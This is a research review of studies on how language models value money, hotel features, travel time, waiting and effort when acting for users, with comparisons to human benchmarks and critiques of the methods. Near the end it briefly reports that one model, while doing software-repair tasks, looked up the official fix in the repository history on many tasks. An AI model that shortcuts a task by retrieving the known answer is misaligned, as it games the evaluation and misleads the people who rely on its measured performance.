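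In *Your Reviews Replicate You*, Xuan, Hwang and Lee (2026) report much better predictions of individuals. They built "digital twins" of 200 active members of a Reddit forum about computer monitors by letting GPT-5.1 search each member's past posts. They then found 163 posts in which a member compared two options, such as two types of screen, and said which was better. Using only older posts, the twins correctly predicted the member's preference in 149 cases (91%), although the paper gives the accuracy as 87.73%.

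The twins only had to choose between two options, while the models in the Korean study had to get a whole series of answers right, including an exact price. The twins also had an easier source, since people who write hundreds of posts about monitors have often made their tastes clear. Xuan and colleagues do not report how often a twin would have been right by always picking the more popular option, so some of the 91% may reflect common taste rather than knowledge of the individual. They also did not ask the members to make the choices between whole products that the twins later made. Those choices did not include prices, so they cannot show what anyone would pay.

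### Is the problem the model or the question?

Researchers who are optimistic about simulated shoppers tend to blame errors on how the question is asked. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025), Maier, Rismal and colleagues had models rate how likely they were to buy personal care products. When GPT-4o had to answer with a number from 1 to 5, it nearly always chose 3, while most people chose 4 or 5. The spread of ratings became much more realistic when the researchers let it answer in a sentence, then converted the sentence to a rating by measuring how similar it was to five reference statements.

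The team, from Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs, compared the models' ratings with 57 surveys of 9,300 people. Even two random halves of a human panel do not rank products identically, so the researchers used the correlation between the halves as a ceiling. The correlation between the models' ratings and people's reached about 90% of that ceiling.

A model can match the spread of people's ratings without ranking products as people do. When the researchers left out the customers' age, income and other traits, Gemini 2.0 Flash's ratings matched the human spread even better, but their correlation with people's ranking of the products fell from 92% of the ceiling to 50%. The ratings were positive for everything, as people's are, but no longer distinguished good products from bad ones. NIM's *Leaving Insight to Digital Twins?* describes a separate test by a market research institute,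 in which the sentence method gave more realistic brand ratings than asking for numbers directly, though the ratings were still too favorable and too uniform.

Maier and colleagues conclude that many of the known failures come from asking models for numbers. Choi and colleagues found little benefit from changing the prompt. They think the limits lie in the models themselves, and that overcoming them may require new designs or training methods. Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2026) take a middle position in *Large Language Models for Market Research*. They argue that replacing people's answers with a model's can make bias worse, but that a statistical method can combine the two safely.

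The two sides also judge success differently. A company with fifty product ideas and the budget to test five needs a model that ranks ideas roughly as customers would, and Maier and colleagues' results suggest that models can do this for personal care products. Setting a price is harder because the model must correctly estimate both the dollar amount customers would pay and how that amount varies among them. Purchase intent does not provide the dollar amount, since someone who would "definitely" buy a toothpaste at $3 may refuse it at $4. None of these studies has shown that a model can get both the amount and the variation right for a product that people haven't been surveyed about.

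### Booking a hotel room for someone else

An assistant that shops for a user succeeds if it buys what that user would have bought. The hotel experiments below can show whether a model makes stable trade-offs and adjusts them sensibly when it learns something about the user. They cannot measure success directly because they had no real users.

In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) told models that a user relied on them for every decision. The models made 240 choices between two rooms in a Hong Kong hotel. The rooms cost HK$1,600 to HK$3,200 a night (about US$210 to $415) and differed in six other features. The features came from a 2015 study of human travelers, which provides a benchmark.

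| Feature | People | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor view | 771 | 352 | 240 | 252 |
| Each higher floor | 22 | 18 | 7 | 11 |
| Access to the hotel club | 437 | 1,701 | 1,411 | 787 |
| Wine and beer in the free minibar | 226 | 421 | 258 | 161 |
| Smartphone for guests | 164 | 1,273 | 378 | 159 |
| Free cancellation | 122 | 1,425 | 730 | 421 |

*Willingness to pay in Hong Kong dollars. The models' figures are averages over the two orders in which the rooms appeared.*

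The models differed from people in which features they valued most, as well as in how much they would pay. People valued the view most and would pay little for free cancellation, while all three models put the club first and cancellation second. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the newest of the three, made the most consistent choices, but it was closest to people on only three of the six features (the club, the smartphone and cancellation). Reusens and colleagues use the human figures only to give a sense of scale, not as correct answers. This is sensible, because an assistant that doesn't know the user's plans may have good reason to pay for flexibility.

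The values also depended heavily on the length of the description, which is harder to defend. When the researchers deleted the prompt's mention that the club served breakfast and evening cocktails, the value of club access fell by about half in all three models. When they added a sentence about sunsets and famous people's boats to the description of the harbor view, the view's value nearly doubled for Gemini and more than quadrupled for the other two. Some of this may be reasonable, since a club that serves breakfast is worth more than one that might not. But it also means a hotel could raise what an assistant will pay by writing more about a feature.

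Information about the user moved the values in the right direction but much too far. In one version, the prompt said that the user was on a business trip and that the company was paying for everything and wanted the stay to be as comfortable as possible. Gemini's willingness to pay for club access rose to HK$92,562 a night, about 29 times the price of the most expensive room. This estimate is unrealistic because it was calculated by dividing by the effect of price on Gemini's choices, which was close to zero. When the prompt also included three past choices of the more expensive room, Gemini began to prefer higher prices for their own sake, and the method could no longer produce a meaningful estimate.

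In another version, the user was a student who wanted to travel as cheaply as possible. Gemini chose the cheaper room every time, and the other two models chose it more than 95% of the time. Real travelers on a budget might pay a few dollars more for a room they could cancel. In both cases, a model treated a description of the user as a strict rule, though the user probably wanted a different trade-off.

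The researchers also tried several smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, but got no usable values from them. Some always chose the first room, and others seemed to favor higher prices.

### Comparing 28 models on the same hotels

The largest experiment of this kind is *PriceBench* (2026), by Pavel Kireyev of the London School of Economics. It gave 28 models from eight companies 3,600 choices among 179 real New York hotels, with the hotels in each choice listed in two orders. The main analysis uses the half of the choices that offered two hotels.

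Five small models chose the first hotel 88% to 100% of the time, so their choices can't be used to infer what they valued. The other 23 responded to differences between the hotels, and nearly all of them preferred lower prices. More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict how much they would pay for quality.

Kireyev measured quality by the hotel's guest review score, out of ten. His main model uses the logarithm of price, so that a 10% increase has the same effect on a cheap room as on an expensive one. The dollar value of a review point then depends on the room's price:

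value of one point = *b*(review score) / −*b*(log price) × price

For GPT-5.4, the ratio of the coefficients is about 0.43, so a point is worth $107 on a $250 room. Across the 20 models with reliable estimates, the value ranged from $68 for Gemma 2 9B to $1,071 for Phi-4 Mini, with a median of $269. The formula is most accurate for small differences, so Phi-4 Mini's figure is better read as roughly $107 for a tenth of a point. Models from the same family could differ a lot, with values of $222 for GPT-5.4 Mini and $500 for GPT-5.4 Nano. On the same set of tasks, GPT-5.4 booked rooms at an average of $247 a night and Phi-4 Mini at $393.

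People seem to pay much less for a good score. Kireyev converted the results of earlier studies to the same scale. In studies of how review scores affect hotel prices, a point was worth $2 to $22, and in studies of real bookings it was worth between zero and about $61. The lowest figure for any model was above both ranges. The comparison is rough, because people search through many pages of hotels and spend their own money, while the models saw two complete descriptions side by side and spent nothing. Kireyev has not given his tasks to people, though he has released them so that others can.

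The dollar values also depended on the prompt, as they did in Hong Kong.

| Model | Direct answer | Booking for a "value-conscious" client | Reasoned answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | $70 | $215 | $37 |
| Qwen3 4B | $128 | $150 | $56 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $212 | $427 | $176 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | $462 | $748 | $281 |
| Phi-4 Mini | $1,020 | $1,063 | $147 |

*Value of one review point on a $250 room. Kireyev compared the prompts on a subset of the tasks, so the direct answers differ slightly from the main results.*

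When users called themselves value-conscious, every model in the table was willing to pay more for quality, though such users presumably hope to spend less. Reasoning lowered the amounts and brought Gemma 2 and Qwen3 within the range of the human studies. Kireyev emphasizes that the models' ranking stayed broadly the same under each prompt, which is useful for choosing between models. But a user pays the dollar amount, which varied as much as sevenfold for a single model.

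Of the 23 models, 11 preferred all five major chains to a comparable independent hotel, though the number fell to seven once Kireyev accounted for neighborhood. GPT-5.4's preference for Wyndham was the strongest. Even after the adjustment, its coefficient was 1.23, which means its odds of choosing a Wyndham over a similar independent hotel were about 3.4 to 1. Models from the same company were no more alike in their brand preferences than models from different companies.

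### What else influences a shopping agent

*What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested models in a mock online store that showed eight products at a time, asking them to buy one for a typical person. Some of the tests had a right answer. When the products were identical except that one was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 failed to pick the cheaper one about 9% of the time. When one product was rated just 0.1 stars higher than the rest at the same price, GPT-4.1 failed to pick it about 15% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4 about 29%. The models made fewer mistakes when the differences were larger.

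A product's position on the page also affected the choice. Moving a product from the bottom row to the top multiplied Claude Sonnet 4's odds of choosing it over any given rival by about 3.4. All three models in this part of the study preferred the top row, but they preferred different columns. Telling a model to ignore position made little difference. An update to Gemini 2.5 Flash switched its preference from the bottom row to the top, so an update can change which products an assistant favors without the user knowing.

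*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025) compares how language models and people choose between products. Price changes shifted people's choices by 9.4 percentage points, rating changes by 5, changes in product order by 4 and persuasive messages by 9.9. The same kinds of change shifted the models' choices by 90 points or more in some cases. When two products had the same rating, some models picked the cheaper one almost every time.

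A bigger shift in choices does not necessarily mean a higher willingness to pay. If a model always takes the cheaper of two equal products, a one-cent discount can shift its choices by 100 percentage points. The same discount changes only some people's choices, because their tastes and attention differ. To tell whether a preference is strong or just consistent, researchers have to find out how much money would offset it.

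Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured how large a price increase a sales message could offset. They showed models two equivalent products, added a sentence such as "Recommended by audio experts" to one of them, and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. With six of the messages, models chose the product at least 95% of the time at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel the message's effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%.

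The researchers avoid calling these amounts willingness to pay, because the prompt did not describe a user with a budget or give the model any stake in the result. Paying extra because of some messages could be sensible, since a product that 10,000 customers have chosen may really be better. But one of the messages with the strongest effects gave no such reason to pay more. The models would pay more for a product described as kept by 9 out of 10 buyers than for one described as returned by 1 out of 10, although both descriptions give the same return rate.

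## The price of an hour: travel, waiting and discomfort

An hour of the user's time has no listed price, unlike a hotel room. An assistant that takes a slower route to avoid a toll, or agrees to a later appointment in return for a refund, therefore has to decide for itself what that time is worth.

Researchers have measured how language models value time in two ways. One is to have a model rank routes that differ in price and travel time, as drivers do in transport surveys, which shows how much it would pay to save time (its willingness to pay). The other is to offer the user money for a delay and find the smallest sum the model accepts (its willingness to accept). The same model could give very different figures in the two tests, so each needs its own human comparison. Of the studies below, only the ranking study included one.

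### Ranking thirteen routes

*Valuing Time in Silicon*, by Yan, Liu and Yin of the University of Michigan, gave GPT-4o a task from a survey of American drivers that Calfee and colleagues published in 2001. The task is to rank 13 ways of making the same trip from best to worst.

| Travel time | Prices with trucks on the road | Price without trucks |
|---|---|---|
| 40 minutes | Free | $0.35 |
| 30 minutes | $0.35, $0.70, $1.00 | $0.70 |
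| 20 minutes | $0.35, $0.70, $1.35 | $1.75 |
| 10 minutes | $2.00, $3.35 | $4.00 |

*The 13 options. A second list had the same structure, with times and prices about one and a half times as large.*

Six of the options are each worse than another on the list. For example, a 30-minute drive among trucks costs $0.70, while a 20-minute one costs $0.35. The other options involve trade-offs. With trucks on the road, cutting the trip from 20 minutes to 10 raises the price from $0.35 to $2.00. A driver who prefers the faster route would pay $1.65 to save ten minutes, and so values an hour at $9.90 or more.

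To get a single figure from whole rankings, the researchers used a *rank-ordered logit model*. It treats a ranking as a series of choices, in which the driver picks the best of 13 options, then the best of the remaining 12, and so on until one is left. Each option has a utility:

*U* = *b*(price) × price + *b*(time) × minutes + *b*(trucks) × trucks

If *U*₁ is the utility of the option in first place, *U*₂ that of the option in second place and so on, the probability of the whole ranking is

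e^(*U*₁) / (e^(*U*₁) + … + e^(*U*₁₃)) × e^(*U*₂) / (e^(*U*₂) + … + e^(*U*₁₃)) × … × e^(*U*₁₂) / (e^(*U*₁₂) + e^(*U*₁₃))

The researchers estimated the coefficients that made GPT-4o's rankings most probable. The value of travel time is *b*(time) / *b*(price). Suppose an extra minute of travel lowers utility by 0.066 and an extra dollar in price lowers it by 0.5. A minute is then worth 0.066 / 0.5 = $0.132, and an hour is worth $7.92.

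Each prompt gave the purpose of the trip and a persona's wage, sex, age group and education. GPT-4o produced 60 rankings for every combination. The instruction to think step by step applied only after the model had written its ranking, so the rankings were direct answers.

| | Value of an hour | Share of hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, $15 wage | $6.74 | 45% |
| GPT-4o, $25 wage | $7.80 | 31% |
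| GPT-4o, $35 wage | $8.38 | 24% |
| GPT-4o, $50 wage | $8.77 | 18% |
| GPT-4o, average | $7.92 | 30% |
| Drivers, adjusted for inflation | $6.02 to $10.56 | 14% to 26% |

All four of GPT-4o's dollar values are within the human range, and the researchers conclude that it is highly similar to people on average. But as a share of the person's wage, its values were within the human range for the two higher wages and well above it for the $15 wage, where GPT-4o valued an hour at nearly half of what the person earned.

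The drivers' own figures are also lower than typical estimates, including the value the US Department of Transportation suggests. The researchers think the design of the 2001 survey may explain the difference, and the prices it listed are probably part of the reason.

### How the listed prices change the answer

The researchers repeated the task with five lists at higher prices. They replaced the 2001 prices with ones closer to current tolls on Californian express lanes, then scaled these up and down, keeping the travel times the same. Across all six lists, including the original, the average cost of saving an hour ranged from $6.60 to $48.50.

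| Average price of saving an hour on the list | GPT-4o's value of an hour |
|---|---|
| $6.60 (original survey) | $8 |
| $9.70 | $11 |
| $19.40 | $20 |
| $29.10 | $28 |
| $38.80 | $34 |
| $48.50 | $43 |

*Calculated from the regression results in the study, for a woman in her twenties with a degree and a $25 wage who is on a business trip.*

The persona is the same in every row, but the value of her time rises from $8 to $43 an hour and always stays close to the average on the list.

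This can happen when someone ignores how large the prices are and always gives the same ranking. If every price rises fivefold and the ranking stays the same, the statistical model gives each dollar one fifth the weight, so the estimated value of an hour is five times as high. Someone who valued an hour at $8 would move the fast routes down the ranking as they became more expensive, and the estimate would stay at $8. Between the $9.70 list and the $48.50 list, every price rises fivefold and GPT-4o's estimated value of an hour rises 3.9-fold, which suggests that its rankings responded only a little to the higher prices.

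*Valuing Time in Silicon* cites research on travel surveys which found that people's estimates also rise with the prices listed, and it counts this as another similarity between people and models. One plausible reason is that drivers rarely know what ten minutes are worth to them, so they take the listed prices as a guide to what is normal and choose a value somewhere in the middle. A model may do something similar. But the paper does not say how steeply people's estimates rise, so the similarity is only that both increase with the prices.

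This affects how to interpret the match between $7.92 and the human range. GPT-4o and the drivers saw the same list, which makes the comparison fairer than most with a published benchmark. However, the researchers adjusted the drivers' values for inflation but left the prices on GPT-4o's list at 2001 levels. On the $9.70 list, which is about 47% more expensive, GPT-4o's average across all personas comes to just under $11, slightly above the top of the human range. If inflation were treated consistently, GPT-4o might look somewhat more willing than people to pay for speed. Neither comparison shows what GPT-4o would pay when a user asks it to choose between two real trains.

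### Richer travelers

Economists summarize how the value of time changes with income by an *income elasticity*, which is roughly the percentage by which the value rises when income rises by 1%. For GPT-4o on the original list, it is

ln(8.77 / 6.74) / ln(50 / 15) = 0.263 / 1.204 ≈ 0.22

The wage more than triples, while the value of an hour rises by 30%. At this elasticity, doubling the wage raises the value of an hour by about 16%. If people valued an hour at a fixed share of their income, the elasticity would be 1 and doubling the wage would double the value.

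GPT-4o's elasticity was between 0.16 and 0.27 on all six lists. The researchers compared it with the human elasticities in Shires and de Jong's 2009 review of travel-time studies. The human figures are considerably higher and differ between business trips, commuting and other travel, while GPT-4o's were nearly the same for every purpose.

The other details in the persona had small effects. GPT-4o valued an hour of leisure travel 10% to 14% below an hour of business travel, and a man's hour 3% to 7% above a woman's. Age and education made little difference. All of these effects are much smaller than the effect of the price list, even though the prompt included the persona's wage but not whether the tolls were high or low for the area.

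The weak response to income is a problem for anyone who wants to use models to simulate drivers. A planner considering an express lane needs to know who would pay to use it. Simulations based on GPT-4o would overstate the lane's appeal to low earners and understate its relative appeal to high earners.

A single model is also weak evidence about models in general. The December 2025 revision of *Valuing Time in Silicon* added two more models. All three responded to income, trip purpose and listed prices in broadly human-like ways, but only some had an average value of time close to people's, and the size and sometimes the direction of the effects differed between models. The revision is more cautious than the earlier version and concludes that models need rigorous validation before anyone uses them in this role.

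*Utilizing large language models to simulate parking search* reports a similar pattern for the end of the trip. A model answering as a survey participant preferred parking that was cheap, close and quick to find, and it would pay more to save time when its persona had a higher income. Economists expect effects in this direction, but GPT-4o's rankings show that a model can still get their size wrong.

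### Paying the user to put up with something

In a 2026 study in *Communications of the ACM*, Cedro and colleagues reversed the trade by having six models decide whether a user should accept money for an inconvenience. The offers covered time in a waiting room, extra walking, hunger and pain. The user would feel the pain, whereas some other tests threaten the model itself with a penalty.

The study compared the models with one another, not with people, and it calls for research into what people want from assistants in these situations. But some answers look wrong even without a human benchmark, such as accepting €1 on the user's behalf for a ten-hour wait, or refusing €1,000 for a wait of zero minutes.

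The models' refusals of free money seem more likely to come from overlooking the zero than from suspecting a catch. When the models reasoned before answering, DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4o stopped refusing altogether, and Llama, Mixtral and Claude refused much less often. Reasoning should have given them more chance to mention a catch if they suspected one. People do turn down offers that seem too good because they suspect a hidden catch, which psychologists call a *phantom cost*. An assistant that reads a user's email also has good reason to be suspicious, since a message offering €1,000 for nothing is probably a scam.

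Reasoning also largely removed the odd tendency of DeepSeek V3 and Mixtral to refuse sums of exactly €10 or €100. But it lowered the price of an hour's wait, and the boundary between refused and accepted offers became noisier in all six models. The answers given with reasoning were therefore more sensible in extreme cases but less precise in ordinary ones. Neither set of answers is clearly the model's real valuation, and a user who switches reasoning on or off may get a different price without knowing it.

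The largest differences came from the language of the prompt.

| Language | Llama | Mixtral | The other four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | €6.14 | €90.32 | €0.37 to €16.34 |
| Dutch | €1.72 | Over €1,000 | €0.52 to €29.99 |
| Chinese | Over €1,000 | Over €1,000 | €0.70 to €5.94 |

*Smallest refund accepted for the wait, from direct answers.*

In English, Llama and Mixtral had mostly accepted between €1 and €10 for waiting. Changing the language raised every model's price, except that GPT-4o's and Claude's fell in Chinese. Living costs are not so much higher among speakers of French, Dutch or Chinese that they could explain these prices, although a model could reasonably infer from the language where the user lives and what things cost there. Living costs certainly cannot explain why Mixtral would refuse €900 in Dutch for a wait that it accepted for a few euros in English.

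Such extreme values make averages misleading. Llama's average over the study's eleven versions of the prompt was €92.31, but nearly all of that comes from the Chinese version, which the researchers counted as €1,000. The other ten average €1.54, and on those versions Llama's values were among the lowest and most stable in the study.

Writing the request in the first person raised the price for some models and lowered it for others. For Gemini and Mixtral, the price also depended noticeably on whether the prompt described the user as male or female. A single space in the prompt changed one of Gemini 2.0 Flash's answers from yes to no, even at a sampling temperature of zero.

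### The same hour in 193 countries

He and colleagues, a University of Antwerp team that includes several of the same researchers, tested whether knowing where the user lives also changes a model's answers. They kept the prompt in English and changed only the country, using all 193 member states of the United Nations. In the prompt, the user has arrived at a prepaid appointment and can get part of the price back by waiting 60 minutes. The waiting room has snacks and a bathroom, and the user has nothing else to do that day. The model had to answer yes or no without reasoning first. The researchers tested five recent models with three wordings of the prompt, and asked about every offer five times.

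| Model | Africa | Asia | Europe | North America | Oceania | South America |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | $13.10 | $16.10 | $20.70 | $15.30 | $15.10 | $16.80 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | $2.30 | $3.70 | $6.60 | $3.80 | $4.30 | $3.00 |
| GLM-5.2 | $1.10 | $2.70 | $6.30 | $3.20 | $2.60 | $1.60 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | $4.60 | $5.50 | $8.80 | $6.50 | $5.60 | $6.50 |
| Mistral Large 3 | $16.50 | $16.20 | $18.50 | $17.50 | $18.20 | $15.40 |

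*Average refund accepted for an hour's wait, over three wordings. Each country counts equally, so the North American figure mostly reflects Central America and the Caribbean.*

Every model set its highest price for Europe, and four of the five set their lowest for Africa, while Mistral Large 3 set its lowest for South America. GLM-5.2's price for an hour in Europe was almost six times its price for an hour in Africa, but Mistral Large 3's was only 12% higher. The choice of model often mattered more than the continent. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5's price for an hour in Africa was about twice DeepSeek V4 Pro's price for an hour in Europe.

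Wording also mattered a lot, at least for three of the models. GPT-5.4 Mini gave nearly the same value to every country under one wording, but its values clearly differed between countries under the other two. Claude Haiku 4.5's average for Africa was $13.10, with a standard deviation of $10 across the wordings. DeepSeek V4 Pro's and GLM-5.2's values varied much less.

He and colleagues compared the models' values with three national statistics: economic output per person (adjusted for the cost of living), average income, and a patience score from surveys about choosing between money now and money later. The table shows *R*², the share of the differences between countries that a straight line through the data accounts for.

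| Model | Output per person | Average income | Patience score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.64 | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| GLM-5.2 | 0.54 | 0.84 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 0.29 | 0.39 | 0.16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.07 |

*Averages over three wordings, or two for Mistral Large 3.*

DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 followed average income closely. The researchers suggest that these models learned from their training text to treat an hour as lost earnings. The statistics cover different sets of countries. When the team used the same 83 countries for each, average income was still the best predictor for these two models, but output per person did at least as well for the other three. The patience scores, a loose proxy for the value of time, predicted little for any model.

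### What the price limits hide

The study could only record values between $1 and $25. The researchers chose the upper limit after a trial in ten countries with offers of $20, $30 and $40. Four of the five models mostly accepted $20 in the trial, but acceptances peaked at $30, so the researchers could have predicted that some values would be above $25.

GLM-5.2's average of $1.10 for Africa means that it accepted the smallest offer, or close to it, in nearly every African country. Its true switching point could be 90 cents or 5 cents, so the gap between its figures for Europe and Africa may be much wider than sixfold. Under one wording, Claude Haiku 4.5 reached the upper limit of $25 in most countries, and Mistral Large 3 reached it in all of them. These entries hide any differences between countries above $25 and raise the averages in the table. Without that wording, Mistral Large 3's figure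 for Africa would be about $12.

Some models may not have a clear switching point. Before the main experiment, the team varied the number of offers between $1 and $25 and the spacing between them. Mistral Large 3's value for an hour in Afghanistan ranged from $12.30 to more than $25, while DeepSeek V4 Pro's value for an hour in Switzerland stayed between $8.50 and $10. Mistral saw each offer separately, so the other offers could not have affected its answers the way the price lists affected GPT-4o, which saw all 13 routes at once. More likely, Mistral's answers went back and forth as the offers rose, so the point where the fitted curve crossed one half depended on which offers the team included.

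### Is it accurate to price time by country?

He and colleagues report that models tend to undervalue the time of people in Asia and South America. They fitted a straight line relating each model's values to the logarithm of output per person, then counted the countries above the line. On average, 52% of European countries and 53% of African ones were above it, compared with only 28% of Asian countries and 24% of South American ones. For DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, no South American country was above the line.

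This may have more to do with the line than with the continents. Imagine a model that treats three countries identically and values an hour at the same share of income in each:

| Output per person | Model's value of an hour | Value on the fitted line | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $0.50 | −$0.25 | Overvalued |
| $20,000 | $2.00 | $3.50 | Undervalued |
| $80,000 | $8.00 | $7.25 | Overvalued |

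Values proportional to income form a curve when plotted against income on a logarithmic scale. A straight line fitted to that curve runs above the middle and below both ends, so middle-income countries look undervalued even if the model has no bias. Asia and South America have many middle-income countries, and the two models with the starkest result for South America are also the two that followed average income most closely. The study's figures are not enough to tell whether there is a real bias.

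Another limitation of the line is that it only compares a model with itself. It can show that a model values time in Peru less than the model's own pattern would predict, but not whether $3 is the right price for an hour there. To find that out, someone would have to make Peruvians the same offer. He and colleagues did not survey anyone, and they treat the national statistics as reference points, not as correct answers.

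A simple rule based on income would probably be inaccurate too, because travelers in low- and middle-income countries value an hour at about twice the share of their wages that Europeans do. A model that applied the European share everywhere would value an hour in poorer countries at about half of what travelers there do.

### Is it fair?

He and colleagues take no position on whether models should price time differently across countries. They note that some variation is reasonable because wages, living costs and the real cost of a delay differ between countries, but that valuing people's time differently can also seem unfair.

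One argument for the differences is that money is worth more to someone who has less of it. This is stronger than the usual economic argument, that waiting costs people their wages, because the user here has nothing else to do that day. Suppose a user lives on $4 a day and someone offers them $20 to sit in a waiting room for an hour. If the assistant holds out for $25 because it would demand that much for a user in Switzerland, it sets the same price for both users, and the poorer one loses five days' income. If the assistant's job is to choose what the user would choose, it should accept the $20.

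The strength of that argument depends on who uses the valuation. When the assistant decides whether to accept a refund, a low price means the user waits more often and gets paid for it. When a company asks a model how much compensation to offer for a delay, a low price means a customer in Kenya gets less than a customer in France for the same wait. The first use can also affect the second. A company that learned that assistants accept $2 for African users and $7 for European ones could lower its offers in Africa to match, and accepting small refunds would then hurt the users it was supposed to help.

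Country is also a crude guide to what a person can afford. A surgeon in Nairobi may earn more than a student in Paris, but a model given only their locations will put a higher value on the student's time. The prompts in this experiment included nothing else about the user, so the results can't show whether a model would stop relying on the national average if it were also given the person's income. GPT-4o's rankings give some reason to doubt it, since GPT-4o was given each driver's exact wage and its valuation changed by only 30% between the lowest wage and the highest. But GPT-4o is an older model and was ranking toll roads, and nobody has yet tested a model by giving it both a country and a wage.

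## Whether models treat effort as a cost

An assistant that accepts a refund as compensation for a user's wait or extra walking puts a price on the user's time or effort, but this doesn't show how it treats its own work. People will give up money to avoid hard work, and researchers have looked for something similar in language models by promising them pay, measuring how much the models write while solving a problem, and letting them choose between tasks.

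### How people price effort

Psychologists often measure the cost of mental effort with the *n-back* task. Letters appear on a screen one at a time, and the participant says whether each one matches the letter *n* places earlier. The 1-back only requires noticing when a letter appears twice in a row. In the 4-back, the participant must remember the last four letters and update that list with every new one.

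After practicing several levels of a task, participants choose which one to repeat for money. In an example from *Domain-general cognitive motivation*, a person can do either the 1-back or the harder 2-back for $2 and picks the 1-back. The next offer is $1 for the 1-back or $2 for the 2-back, and the offers keep changing until the person likes both equally. Suppose this happens when the 1-back pays $1.40. The person is then willing to give up 60 cents, or 30% of the $2, to avoid the extra difficulty. Participants actually repeat the task and collect the money, which *What Is the Subjective Cost of Cognitive Effort?* counts as an advantage over hypothetical questions. Researchers can also make every level last equally long, so that the 60 cents reflects difficulty and not time.

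This fall in a reward's value as the work gets harder is called *effort discounting*. *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying the subjective value of information* compares three common formulas for it:

linear: *V* = *R* − *kE*

parabolic: *V* = *R* − *kE*²

hyperbolic: *V* = *R* / (1 + *kE*)

*V* is what the reward is worth to the person, *R* is the amount on offer and *E* is the effort required. A higher *k* means that the person is less willing to work. Here is what each formula implies for a $4 reward:

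| Effort level | Linear, *k* = 0.8 | Parabolic, *k* = 0.2 | Hyperbolic, *k* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3.20 | $3.80 | $2.67 |
| 2 | $2.40 | $3.20 | $2.00 |
| 3 | $1.60 | $2.20 | $1.60 |
| 4 | $0.80 | $0.80 | $1.33 |

Under the parabolic formula, each extra unit of effort reduces a reward's value by more than the last. Physical effort seems to work this way in people. Climbing a few stairs hardly reduces the value of a reward, but climbing several flights reduces it noticeably, according to *Behavioral Modeling of Human Choices Reveals Dissociable Effects of Physical Effort*. Delay has the opposite pattern, with the first days of waiting reducing the value most.

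Mental effort is less well understood. In *Exaggerated frontoparietal control over cognitive effort-based decision-making in young women*, rewards lost value with each step up in *n*-back difficulty for both patients with anorexia and the comparison group. But *Need for Cognition is associated with a preference for higher task load* notes that researchers have not established which formula best describes this loss of value, and some people prefer the harder levels.

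Economists also use *real-effort tasks*, such as counting the zeros in a large table. They might pay people for each correct count, then see whether higher pay leads to more or better work.

A model's statements about effort may not match how it works. For example, it may call alphabetizing tedious because people do, yet alphabetize as carefully as it does anything else. If a model treats effort as a cost, it should give something up to avoid work, or work harder when it gets something in return.

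There is very little direct evidence on how models compare with people. None of the studies below gave people and models the same choice between easy and hard work at the same pay. The only human data are response times on reasoning tasks and one survey in which people guessed how motivated someone else would be.

### Promising a model money

*Artificial Effort* (Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on eight real-effort tasks, including adding three numbers, counting zeros, decoding letters and solving small Sudoku puzzles. Each model did each task 20 times under each of five prompts. One prompt promised $0.50 per correct answer and another said there would be no pay. Two more repeated these conditions but told the model it was a human participant, and a neutral prompt mentioned neither pay nor people.

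Average accuracy was between 68.1% and 68.6% under all five prompts. For individual models and tasks, the promise of money usually changed accuracy by no more than two answers in 20, in either direction. (Some of the p-values in the paper are above 1, which is impossible, but the averages are so close that this hardly matters.)

Promising money did not make models more accurate on these tasks. This is weaker evidence on whether they treat effort as a cost, because the promise was empty and a model has no use for 50 cents. People might not work harder for imaginary money either, but the study did not test any people.

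The tasks also left little room for extra effort to improve accuracy. The models already averaged 100% on addition. They averaged only 25% on Sudoku, but the researchers limited each response, including any reasoning, to 2,048 *tokens*, which prevented much longer reasoning. Tokens here are the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes, not the currency in Goli and Singh's patience experiment. The comparison of prompts also covers only accuracy, so it would not show whether a model wrote more without getting more answers right.

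Belotti and colleagues conclude that models in effect always exert maximum effort. That is hard to reconcile with reasoning models, which write far more about some problems than others. Users can often choose how much these models write.

### Spending more than a problem needs

Many reasoning models have an *effort setting*, which users can raise to get more reasoning at a higher price. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) tested these settings on eight models, using mathematics, science questions, tasks in a computer terminal and software repairs. To find out whether models save effort on easy problems, the researchers looked only at problems that a model solved at every setting.

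On these problems, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, though the increase was usually smaller. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the average cost of a software repair rose from $0.27 to $1.24, and the agent's average number of calls to the model rose from 14.7 to 28.4. Sun and colleagues compare the setting to a fixed multiplier on computation, because models did not use less when a problem turned out to be easy.

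Part of the extra work at higher settings was checking answers, which took up more of the models' time whether or not they had solved the problem. Another part was looking for an existing answer. The software's history sometimes contained the official repair, and GPT-5.6 Sol read it on 16% of tasks at the low setting and 75% at the second-highest. The runs that looked up the repair more often also cost more, even though looking it up should save work.

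Turning reasoning off did not always reduce the total cost. On terminal tasks and repairs, a model works in many steps and rereads the earlier ones at each step, so extra steps add to the cost. In one comparison, GPT-5.6 Luna averaged 21.5 steps with reasoning off and 5.4 with low reasoning, and the run without reasoning cost 4.6 times as much.

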